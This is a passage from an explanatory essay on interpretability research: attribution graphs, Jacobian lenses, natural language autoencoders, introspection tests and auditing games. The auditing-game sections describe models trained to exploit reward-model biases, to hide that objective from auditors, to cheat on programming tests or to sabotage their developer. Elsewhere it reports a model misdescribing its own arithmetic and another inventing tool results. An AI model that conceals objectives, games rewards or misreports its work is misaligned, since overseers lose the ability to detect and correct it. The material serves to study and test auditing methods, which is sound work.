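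Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting can seem an unfair comparison, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. The objection holds if the aim is to judge how well a method finds concepts, but it doesn't matter to someone who only wants the model to mention baseball. Their own comparison also favours autoencoders in one respect, because they kept the features that best matched a tag and looked likely to steer well, whereas AxBench required each method to handle a list of concepts chosen in advance. Their result shows that some autoencoder features work well when correctly labelled, but a researcher who needs a particular concept may not find it among them.

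## Tracing how a model produced a single answer

A steering experiment tests one cause that researchers already suspect. Tracing instead starts from an answer a model has given and tries to recover the intermediate steps behind it. Anthropic has published two large studies of this kind on models its customers use. Like medical case reports, they describe individual cases closely but leave open how common what they find is.

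### A stand-in for part of the model

Lindsey and colleagues traced answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because a sparse autoencoder covers only one layer, they trained a cross-layer transcoder instead, a network that replaces the model's MLPs and uses readable features in place of neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the transcoder.

A transcoder receives the residual stream that goes into an MLP and tries to produce what the MLP would have added. If x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, the features at that layer have strengths

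a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l)·x(l))

E(l) is a table of weights, and JumpReLU sets every number below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The estimated output of the MLP at layer l is

ŷ(l) = D(1→l)·a(1) + D(2→l)·a(2) + … + D(l→l)·a(l)

where each D is another table of weights. A feature at layer 3 can therefore contribute to the estimated output of layer 3 and of every later layer. This makes the resulting diagrams much simpler, because one feature can replace a chain of near-copies. Training reduces the squared error between the estimated and real outputs, plus a penalty for using many features at once. The version for Haiku had 30 million features across all layers.

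Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives what the team calls a replacement model, a rough copy of the original. For a small research model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy tokens and those the original model got wrong. Small errors in one layer change the next layer's input, so they can build up.

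To study one prompt, the team first runs it through Haiku and records the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's estimate. They add this difference to the transcoder-based copy of the model as an "error node". They also reuse the attention patterns from Haiku's run and the factors it used to rescale its activations. With these corrections, the copy gives exactly the same activations and logits as Haiku on that prompt.

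The match is exact because error nodes correct whatever the transcoders get wrong, so it is not evidence that the features are right. If an MLP writes a 5 and the transcoder estimates 3, the error node adds the missing 2. A transcoder that always estimated 0 would match just as well, because the error nodes would supply everything. The important measure is the share of an answer that passes through features rather than error nodes, since nobody can interpret error nodes.

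### From features to a graph

With attention fixed, each feature affects later ones by simple multiplication. The connection from a source feature s to a target feature t has the value

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the strength of the source, and w(s→t) sums over every route from the source to the target through the residual stream and the attention heads. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 2.4 from a "Texas" feature, 1.0 from a feature that promotes capital cities, −0.4 from a feature that discourages it, and 0.8 from error nodes. The total, 3.8, is the feature's strength if it exceeds the threshold. The researcher can trace the 2.4 further back but not the 0.8, because error nodes have no incoming connections.

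An attribution graph is the set of all these connections for one answer. About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The team therefore prunes the graph, keeping the parts that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. According to Ameisen and colleagues, pruning usually removes 90% of the nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.

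Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections may remain. Researchers read texts on which each feature fires, label the feature, and group similar features by hand. The diagrams in the Haiku study show these groups. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping is subjective and loses information.

The graph also doesn't show why an attention head attended to a particular token. It shows what information the head moved from one token to another, but it treats the attention shares as fixed. When Haiku had to give the opposite of "small" in French, the features for "opposite" seemed to act by changing where heads attended, and the graph omitted this step. For the same reason, the later study of Haiku's wrong answers after a harmful statement needed an extra analysis of queries and keys.

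### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could reach this answer by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or by using a link between the two cities that it memorised from similar sentences in its training text.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which promoted "Austin". Features for the word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals in general, and these promoted "Austin" too. The graph also contained direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

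The graph describes the copy, so the team then tested Haiku itself by inhibiting groups of features, setting them to a negative multiple of their usual strength. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but hardly changed the ones that promote capitals, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" weakened the features that promote capitals and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When the team inhibited the features that promote capitals directly, Haiku gave words that were not capitals.

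In a more demanding test, the team replaced the intermediate step. They traced the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of features for California. When they inhibited the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain that answer. California features that only promoted words connected with California would not explain it either, since "Los Angeles" would then be at least as natural. The answer makes sense if a later step combines "capital" with whichever state the earlier step supplies. The result doesn't show how much of the original "Austin" came from this route and how much from the memorised link. Some other replacements, particularly places that are not US states, had to be applied more strongly, perhaps because they fit less naturally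 into the mechanism.

Changes inside the model are weaker evidence than changes in its answers. The procedure holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues point this out and treat the effects on Haiku's output as the most important check. They also fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not redraw the diagram to suit the results.

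### A rhyme and a sum

In another case, Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before Haiku began the second line. The team had expected it to write that line word by word and find a rhyme at the end. When the team suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Similar steering at other tokens had no effect on the last word.

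To see whether this went beyond one couplet, the team planted "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended the line with the planted word in 70% of cases, so the planning mechanism often works when somebody activates it. It is less clear how often Haiku uses the mechanism without intervention, because the team found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, either Haiku didn't plan the rhyme or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word.

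When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another works like a lookup table, matching a number that ends in 6 and one that ends in 9 with a sum that ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5. No test of outputs could have revealed this method. It differs from the base-ten adder and the full lookup table described earlier, but all three would answer this question correctly. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku instead described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

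The lookup feature also fired in texts that weren't written as arithmetic tests. In one, a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year of publication. The answer is 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the team replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is better evidence of a general mechanism than another sum would be, because the feature performed the same addition in a very different setting.

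### The prompts that are missing

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, though they say the figure is hard to determine precisely. Their published cases come from that quarter, and they describe these cases as a biased sample. They also say that even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

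Suppose researchers trace 100 prompts that seem to need two steps, get a readable graph for 25, and find two-step reasoning in 20 of those. That is 80% of the readable cases, but the share among all 100 could be anywhere from 20% to 95%, depending on what the model did in the other 75.

Tracing another thousand prompts would not narrow this range much if three-quarters of them also gave unreadable graphs, because the missing cases may differ systematically from the others. The method works best when the model uses a few features that people can name and when the important steps happen in MLPs. If Haiku handles other prompts with hundreds of weak associations, or mostly through attention, those prompts are less likely to end up in a paper, and the published cases would make Haiku look more orderly than it is. Drawing prompts at random and reporting the failures would at least show how large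 the problem is.

The same limit affects safety checks. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a hidden deceptive step contributed to an answer, and that tracing would find such a step a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the graph shows no such step, the chance falls to 0.075 / 0.975, or about 7.7%. Lindsey and colleagues similarly say that auditors should change their minds very little when the present method finds no problems, but that a problem it does find may be well worth knowing about.

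### Reading the middle layers as words

Tracing is also slow. The team says a trained reader can spot the main mechanisms in a good graph within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours, but checking it takes longer, and someone has to train the transcoder first. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) introduces a newer method that lists possible intermediate steps as words instead of mapping connections. Most of its experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the main results repeated on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and some analyses on Opus 4.6.

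An older tool, the logit lens, applies the model's final step directly to the residual stream at a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The method works fairly well near the end of a model but poorly in earlier layers, where the same concept may lie in a different direction.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for the missing layers. Suppose that raising one number in the stream at layer 20 by 0.01 raises a certain number in the final stream by 0.03. The rate of change is 3. On another prompt it might be 1, because the later layers respond differently there, and the average over the two prompts is 2. A stream of 5,000 numbers has 5,000 × 5,000 = 25 million such rates, and mathematicians call the table that holds them a Jacobian. For each layer l, the team calculates

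J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

where h is the residual stream, t is the token at which the change happens, and t′ is that token or any later one. The average covers all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts. To read a particular stream h, the team calculates

lens(h) = softmax(W·norm(J(l)·h))

Here norm is the model's final rescaling step and W is its output table. The highest-scoring tokens are those that this state would, on average, make the model more likely to output now or later. Averaging matters because a single prompt's Jacobian also reflects how the model uses a concept in that particular prompt.

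For example, when asked for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 answers 49 without writing out any working. The J-lens shows 21 rising to the top of the list first, then 42 several layers later, and 49 only in the last layers. The team confirmed this order by patching activations.

The list contains only single tokens, so a concept such as "prompt injection" has to appear as two separate words. It doesn't show how the concepts relate to each other or how the model calculated them. In roughly the first third of the layers, the words are mostly noise, and in the last few they are predictions of the next token. The researchers also can't make sense of some lists from the middle layers.

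### From spider to ant

Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens finds it in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Sonnet uses the concept by swapping it for another.

Each word has its own direction at each layer, given by its row in the table W·J(l). The team measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the stream contained and swapped the two amounts. For example, a stream with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would end up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The team left the rest of the stream unchanged. After they made this swap at every token, Sonnet's top answer changed to "6".

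They repeated the test on 50 prompts that each needed an unstated intermediate step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's first choice on 54% of the prompts for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These results are much more informative than a few selected cases because they include the failures. However, the prompts came from researchers who knew what the missing step should be, so the figures do not measure how often Claude reasons this way in ordinary use.

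The swap in the spider example might instead have changed the answer directly, if the "spider" direction overlaps with the direction for "8" and "ant" with "6". In that case, swapping the concepts and swapping the answers should work at the same layers. On Sonnet 4.5, the concept swap took effect earlier than the answer swap, by a median of about 17%, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has calculated the answer.

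The team also tested whether the words in the lens were special or one of many ways to reach the same concept. For 90 prompts, they found a direction for the intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over other prompts that implied it. They split each direction into a part made of J-lens words and a remainder. The J-lens part held about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of the prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and on 6% when the team also kept the J-lens part from changing. A probe could easily have picked up the remainder, even though it had little effect on the answer by itself.

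The swaps were less reliable when one concept had several uses. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed Sonnet's answers about the country's capital, language and continent, as expected if different parts of the model read the same direction. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials (40%). Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 trials. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or its directions for them may not match the lens's directions for the corresponding words, and a failed swap doesn't show which.

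The swap had no effect on some tasks. The team gave Sonnet passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". Sonnet then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about as often in every task, so its presence did not show that Sonnet was using it. Likewise, anyone who finds a suspicious word in the lens can't tell whether the model is using it until they intervene.

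The team interprets these results through global workspace theory, an account of the human mind in which many processes share a small pool of information. People can report what is in the pool and reason with it, while routine processing continues outside it. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, welcome the comparison in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, but stress differences such as a transformer's lack of sustained feedback loops. Hugging Face's *J-Space* concludes that the work neither demonstrates nor rules out subjective experience in Claude. The swaps show what affected an answer whether or not the comparison is right.

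### Tests on open-weight models and a repaired lens

Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude, but anyone with a model's weights and some text can use the method. Neel Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 passages of 128 tokens. Nanda reports in the same set of commentaries that they replicated the study's core claims, and he is persuaded that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory.

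He is more cautious about some details. On some of the Qwen prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept. The two may simply share a direction on those prompts, such as a general "Frenchness" that contributes to both France and Paris. He also expects the lens to miss concepts and produce many false positives, and thinks it is better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. The replication is a real test because a researcher at another company ran it on another developer's model, although Anthropic invited his commentary and gave him an early draft. More results from teams without that connection to Anthropic would be useful, and Neuronpedia's J-lens pages for open-weight models make them easier to get.

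Another fault of the original lens is that its average gives every token in the 1,000 prompts equal weight, even though some produce very noisy rates of change. If nine tokens give a rate of 2 and a tenth gives −38, the average is (18 − 38) / 10 = −2, so one noisy token reverses the direction of the average effect.

In October 2026, Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey described a repair called the J++ lens in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. They sort the activations at each layer into clusters, calculate a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combine the results with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. The J++ lens also changes how the rates are calculated, an idea from another variant, the R-lens, and filters out spurious words. It still has one table per layer, so researchers can use it wherever they used the original.

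Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the method finds intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens, but they call the result preliminary. Because the method learns which clusters are reliable, a fair comparison needs prompts it did not learn from. The code and lenses are public, along with a demonstration on Qwen 3.6 27B, so others can run that comparison. A better lens might also help with the unreadable early layers. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether those layers hold nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens failed to read it.

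### The case for qualitative research

A closely checked case can establish that a mechanism exists. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples existence proofs, a term Michaelov and colleagues also use for a single demonstration of ability. The Sacramento result shows that Haiku can identify a US state as an intermediate step before naming its capital. This refutes the claim that language models only ever recall memorised sentences, but it does not show that Haiku usually works this way or that any other model does.

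Anthropic's *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024) proposes that qualitative work may be more central to interpretability than to other fields. Lindsey and colleagues defend their case studies similarly, comparing their method to a microscope, whose value depends on what people discover with it. Biologists had to describe cells before they could decide what to count. Interpretability researchers have not yet agreed on their field's basic units, and statistics on the wrong units would be useless, however precise.

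They also argue that thinking of the right hypothesis is often the hardest part. A probe could have tested whether Haiku plans its rhymes, but only if somebody had thought to look for the planned word at the line break. The team had expected Haiku to improvise its rhymes, so the graphs did not simply confirm what they already believed. They concede that they did not record their predictions in advance or run a blind comparison, and that their surprise is subjective.

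This is a strong argument for studying individual cases first, but a weaker one for stopping there. A biologist who doubted an early drawing of a cell could prepare a slide and check. But Haiku's weights are private, so outsiders can browse the published graphs but can't trace their own prompts. They also can't inspect the three-quarters of prompts that gave little insight, from which they might learn more about the method than from its successes.

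The later study gives the defence some support, because it used a different method on newer models and again found intermediate concepts and planned rhymes. Sonnet 4.5 ended one couplet with "the coming fight", and the lens already showed "fight" at the start of that line. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "fight" for "light" at every token, the ending became "the morning light". The word before the rhyme had also changed to fit the new ending, much as Haiku's line had changed to end in "habit". The agreement makes it less likely that the first results were an artefact of the transcoder, although both studies come from the same company and the second team knew what the first had found.

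## Testing the methods on models with a known hidden property

Anthropic estimates that attribution graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts. This figure measures how often the method produces an explanation, not how often the explanation is right. Researchers can't count a method's mistakes on an ordinary deployed model because nobody knows the true mechanism inside it. To count them, researchers can train a known property into a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it.

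Suppose a method raises an alarm on 12 of 20 models with a planted hidden goal and on 3 of 20 models without one. Its detection rate is 60% and its false-alarm rate is 15%. If half of all models had hidden goals, an alarm would be right 0.3 / 0.375 = 80% of the time. If only one in twenty did, it would be right about 17% of the time. Calculating these figures requires both rates, which studies of ordinary deployed models don't provide.

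### How Anthropic hid an objective in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers call a blind test of this kind an auditing game. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes one that used a specially trained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The hidden objective involved reward models, which are separate AIs that developers train to imitate human judgement and then use to score a chatbot's answers during training. The chatbot learns to give answers that score highly, so it may learn to exploit any systematic errors the reward model makes.

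The organisers invented 52 such errors, or biases. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even recipes for omelettes. They trained Haiku on made-up documents that presented the biases as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. They held back the other five as a test, and Haiku also exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit. The only thing the 52 behaviours had in common was that Haiku had learned that reward models would score them highly. The organisers therefore concluded that they had given Haiku a general objective, getting high scores from reward models, rather than 47 separate habits.

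The trained model readily disclosed this objective when asked, which would have made the game too easy. The organisers therefore trained it never to reveal the reason for its odd behaviour, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise disclosing it.

### What the four teams found

A strict information barrier kept the four auditing teams from knowing how the organisers had trained the model. The teams had different levels of access to the model and its training data. After a period of open investigation, the organisers showed each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. To win, a team had to name the exploitation of reward-model errors as the cause and identify the biases.

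Three of the four teams won by finding the small part of the training data that described the biases. They could then read the full list or prompt the model for all the information it could produce about the subject. The losing team was the only one without access to the training data.

The best team found the model's hidden property with one researcher in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and used a sparse autoencoder to see which features became active. One of these features was also active on training documents about reward-model biases.

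Anthropic found that searching the training data for texts similar in meaning to the same prompt worked as well as using the autoencoder, because the prompt and the documents both discuss unwanted behaviour in AI systems. The autoencoder may have done little more than find related text, rather than extract a secret from the model's activations.

In a harder test, the autoencoder helped explain why the model added chocolate to an omelette recipe, but a search of the training data did not. Searching for texts similar to the recipe returned only more recipes. Autoencoder features for reward-model biases were active alongside those for cooking while the model was writing the recipe. Switching the bias features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

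Some teams got useful hints without looking inside the model. The model gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy when asked to rate its own personality. When auditors started its answer with the opening of a supposedly private note, it sometimes continued by writing that it should avoid mentioning reward models.

Three wins out of four would be compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%, even if all four teams had been equally skilled and equipped. The teams also differed in more than their access to data, so the result can't establish that data access determined which teams succeeded. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance.

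The same people can't play the game again because they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a 2025 attempt to solve this by replacing them with AI agents that start each investigation from scratch. A single agent won the same game 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the win rate to 42%. The team had used this game to develop the agents, so a new game might have been harder for the agents.

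### Turning activations into sentences

Finding a fault through the training data is of limited use if the data that caused it is extremely rare, or if no particular data caused it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that might avoid this problem by describing activations in ordinary language.

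A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activations from one token and one layer and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only this description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training adjusts both copies to reduce

loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the original list of activations, V(h) is the verbalizer's text, and R turns that text back into a list of numbers. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer learns by trial and error. If it writes two descriptions of the same activations and the reconstruction errors are 0.3 and 0.5, training makes descriptions like the first more likely.

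This formula does not require the text to make sense to a person. In early experiments, some verbalizers began producing garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The team therefore first trained both copies on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. After this training alone, the reconstructions captured 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Further training raised this to 60–80%.

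The team checked for a private code between the two copies by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the information was mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also tested whether the descriptions were connected to the model's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line about a carrot that Haiku had earlier completed with a starving rabbit, and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered Opus along the difference between the results. The new line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time, although some of the lines were odd.

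### Back to the hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the method on the retrained Haiku from the 2025 game. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the team chose because it had no knowledge of the original game. The agent could query the model and, depending on the condition, could also use the new method, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. The team trained both autoencoders on general text that did not include the planted documents.

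An agent's report counted as a win if it established that the model knew of reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with the method and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the descriptions of the model's activations linked this to known reward-model biases. Some descriptions named the invented University of Oxford study that the planted documents had used to present the biases.

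This is a real improvement, but a success rate of about one in seven is low. An auditor who ran 20 investigations would expect two or three correct reports, and would still have to tell them apart from 17 or 18 wrong ones. The method also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours agents found. It mainly helped them connect the behaviours to their cause.

Agents with access to all the training data did better with the method than without it. When they could search only the pretraining data, which contained the planted documents, the method gave them no advantage. An agent that searched for "reward model" found the documents almost immediately.

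Three choices could make the test easier than a real audit:

- **The layer.** The team trained the autoencoder just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model biases. An autoencoder trained two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Someone auditing for an unknown fault would not know which layer to choose.
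- **The starting weights.** The verbalizer began as a copy of the retrained Haiku, so its own weights contained traces of the planted documents. It might mention the Oxford study from memory, whatever the activations hold. A suitable null control would give the same verbalizer activations from the ordinary Haiku and count how often it still mentions reward models.
- **The grading.** Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. The team had expanded an earlier grading rule because it gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model, which is the sort of evidence that the new method produces. They adjusted the rule until it matched their own judgement of 22 reports, then kept it fixed.

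The starting weights are easier to defend than the other two, because a developer auditing its own model could also start from that model's weights. Copying what the model knows may even help, if the auditor treats a description as a lead to investigate and not as a reading of one particular activation.

### Identifying an activation and describing it

The verbalizer often makes false statements about the text the model has just read. Given a passage on Korean historical records, it named a source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often true than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred over several tokens. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

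Anyone with the original text can catch these errors, but a false claim about what the model is planning is much harder to detect, and a good reconstruction doesn't rule it out. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what the activation does. Suppose a verbalizer always wrote "chess" for activations about gardening and "gardening" for activations about chess. The reconstructor could learn the swap and rebuild both perfectly. Paraphrasing or translating the descriptions wouldn't expose the mistake, because the reconstructor would still map the French word for chess to gardening.

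A swap that crude is unlikely after training on sensible summaries, but a milder version of the problem has occurred in practice. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar method that Chalnev developed independently. That method's descriptions were good enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did.

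*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) responds by judging each claim in a description separately, instead of treating a good reconstruction as evidence for the whole text. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) changes the training signal. The usual signal rewards only a good single guess, and very different sets of activations can have the same best guess. For example, if one number in the activations is either −1 or 1 with equal probability, the best guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1. Both values are the same if the number is 0 three-quarters of the time and otherwise −2 or 2 with equal probability. The verbalizer therefore gets no extra reward for describing which case applies.

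Lek and colleagues reward descriptions for narrowing down the whole range of likely activations. In tests on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, this reward kept the gains in useful information while limiting the growth of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims on Claude was substantial but stayed roughly flat during training. The two teams used different models and measures, so both findings may be right.

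Researchers can also test methods against known answers without an elaborate game. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers gave a Qwen model clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without saying so. They then checked whether descriptions of the activations at that point contained phrases such as "mock license records". The results varied so much with the random seed that the researchers did not use them to compare versions of the method. In another test, they added a chosen concept's activation pattern to the model, which let them control exactly what a description should mention.

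### Asking a model about an injected concept

Researchers can also add a known concept to a model's activations and ask the model what has changed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports this experiment on nine Claude models. Each injected pattern, such as one for text in capitals, was a difference between activations, as in steering. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

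Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best, detecting and naming the injected concept about 20% of the time when the layer and strength were suitable. In one example, Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. It did so before writing anything about capital letters, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own text.

Lindsey requires a self-report to be accurate and to depend on the internal state it describes, but not through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, because a model pushed towards the word "love" might output "I am thinking about love" simply because the word has become likely. He did not directly demonstrate that models meet this last requirement, and he warns that further details in their replies, such as how intense the thought seemed, may be invented.

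Other researchers suggested simpler explanations. Hahami and colleagues found in 2025 that a yes-or-no question about injection partly measures a general shift towards answering "yes". An injection that causes this shift would also make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions. Free-form answers have a different problem because they need to be interpreted. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), an AI judge decides whether a reply claims to notice an injected thought and whether it names the right one.

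Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a task in September 2026 that avoids both problems. The prompt contains ten labelled tokens. The researchers either inject a concept at one of them or inject nothing, and the model has to give the label of the affected token or answer "none". They compare the logits of the allowed answers before the model writes anything. The table gives averages over six kinds of label:

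| Model | Correct position after an injection | "None" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. Injecting random directions of the same size gave lower accuracy than that, so the models were not simply responding to the size of the disturbance. Writing the concept's name in the prompt instead of injecting it didn't work well either.

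Some failures don't show up in the averages. With digit labels in shuffled order, Llama answered "none" in only 13% of the runs without an injection, so it usually reported a change that had not happened. The team also tested only concepts that had scored well in an earlier round, so accuracy on concepts in general is probably lower.

Because the models are open-weight, the team could look for the attention heads responsible. In each model, they found 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers that influence whether it reports a change, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer that help select the position. When the team patched in gate outputs from an injection at one position and router outputs from an injection at another, the models named the router's position in about 38% to 40% of trials and the gate's position in 3% to 5%. Resetting the gate heads to their values without an injection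 made position reports much rarer, even with the router outputs from an injected run in place.

Singh and colleagues argue that results like Lindsey's could come from a general ability to detect anything unusual, and they want evidence of a separate process that monitors the model's own states. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change counts as introspection if the report depends on that change internally and is not a direct translation of it. They disagree partly about what "introspection" means. For someone who wants to use self-reports to study a model, it matters more that the task tests whether the model can tell where a change occurred, not what it was about. A model that can locate a strong, artificial change may still be unable to describe its ordinary calculations, as when Haiku claimed to have carried the 1.

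### Do results on planted properties carry over?

A planted property may be easier to find than one that arises naturally in training. Haiku's hidden objective had a single cause, and a small set of documents explained it in full. There would be no such documents for a fault that emerged from millions of unrelated training examples.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much the method of planting a behaviour matters. They trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, using either documents that described the behaviour or conversations that demonstrated it. They also trained each copy not to confess, in one of two ways, which made 56 models in total. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per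 investigation.

The behaviours were the same throughout, but average success fell from 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods to 22.2% for the hardest. The easiest models had learned from documents, as Haiku had learned about its biases in Anthropic's game. Results from that game may therefore overstate how well the methods work.

The comparison of tools also gave different results. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58% by having another model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, which required no access to activations. Tools that read or changed activations raised success on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger training against confession.

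A tool can get poor results even when it finds something relevant, if the agent using it doesn't follow up. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues think better agents may make more use of what the tools find.

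They also acknowledge that all their models had narrow extra training, which earlier work by Minder and colleagues suggests leaves clear traces in the activations. Natural faults may leave fainter traces. But planted properties can also be harder to find than natural faults, because a test model may be trained to hide them from auditors, which developers don't normally do. A low score in an auditing game could therefore underestimate how well a method would do on a fault the model wasn't trained to hide.

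Most of these games also leave false alarms unmeasured, because they include only models with something to find. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models without a planted fault, alongside three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. However, the saboteurs had no training in concealment, and two harmless models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. A method that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still pass both a quarter of the time.

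Success on the retrained Haiku also does not show whether the Haiku that customers used had a hidden objective. Findings about one version of a model may not hold for another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their autoencoders seem to work across different trained versions of a model, but say they did not study this carefully. Anthropic released an open-source replication of the game's model in December 2025, so outsiders can test some of these questions.

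An auditing game with a planted property can expose a bad method without perfectly resembling a real audit. The search of the training data showed that a seemingly impressive autoencoder result had a simpler explanation, and AuditBench showed that several tools made an agent perform worse. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing on many kinds of planted models, since nobody knows which kind is closest to a natural fault. Natural faults can also test a method when independent evidence later confirms the cause, as happened when descriptions of activations in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 led researchers to faulty training data.

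## Developers' investigations of models at release and after incidents

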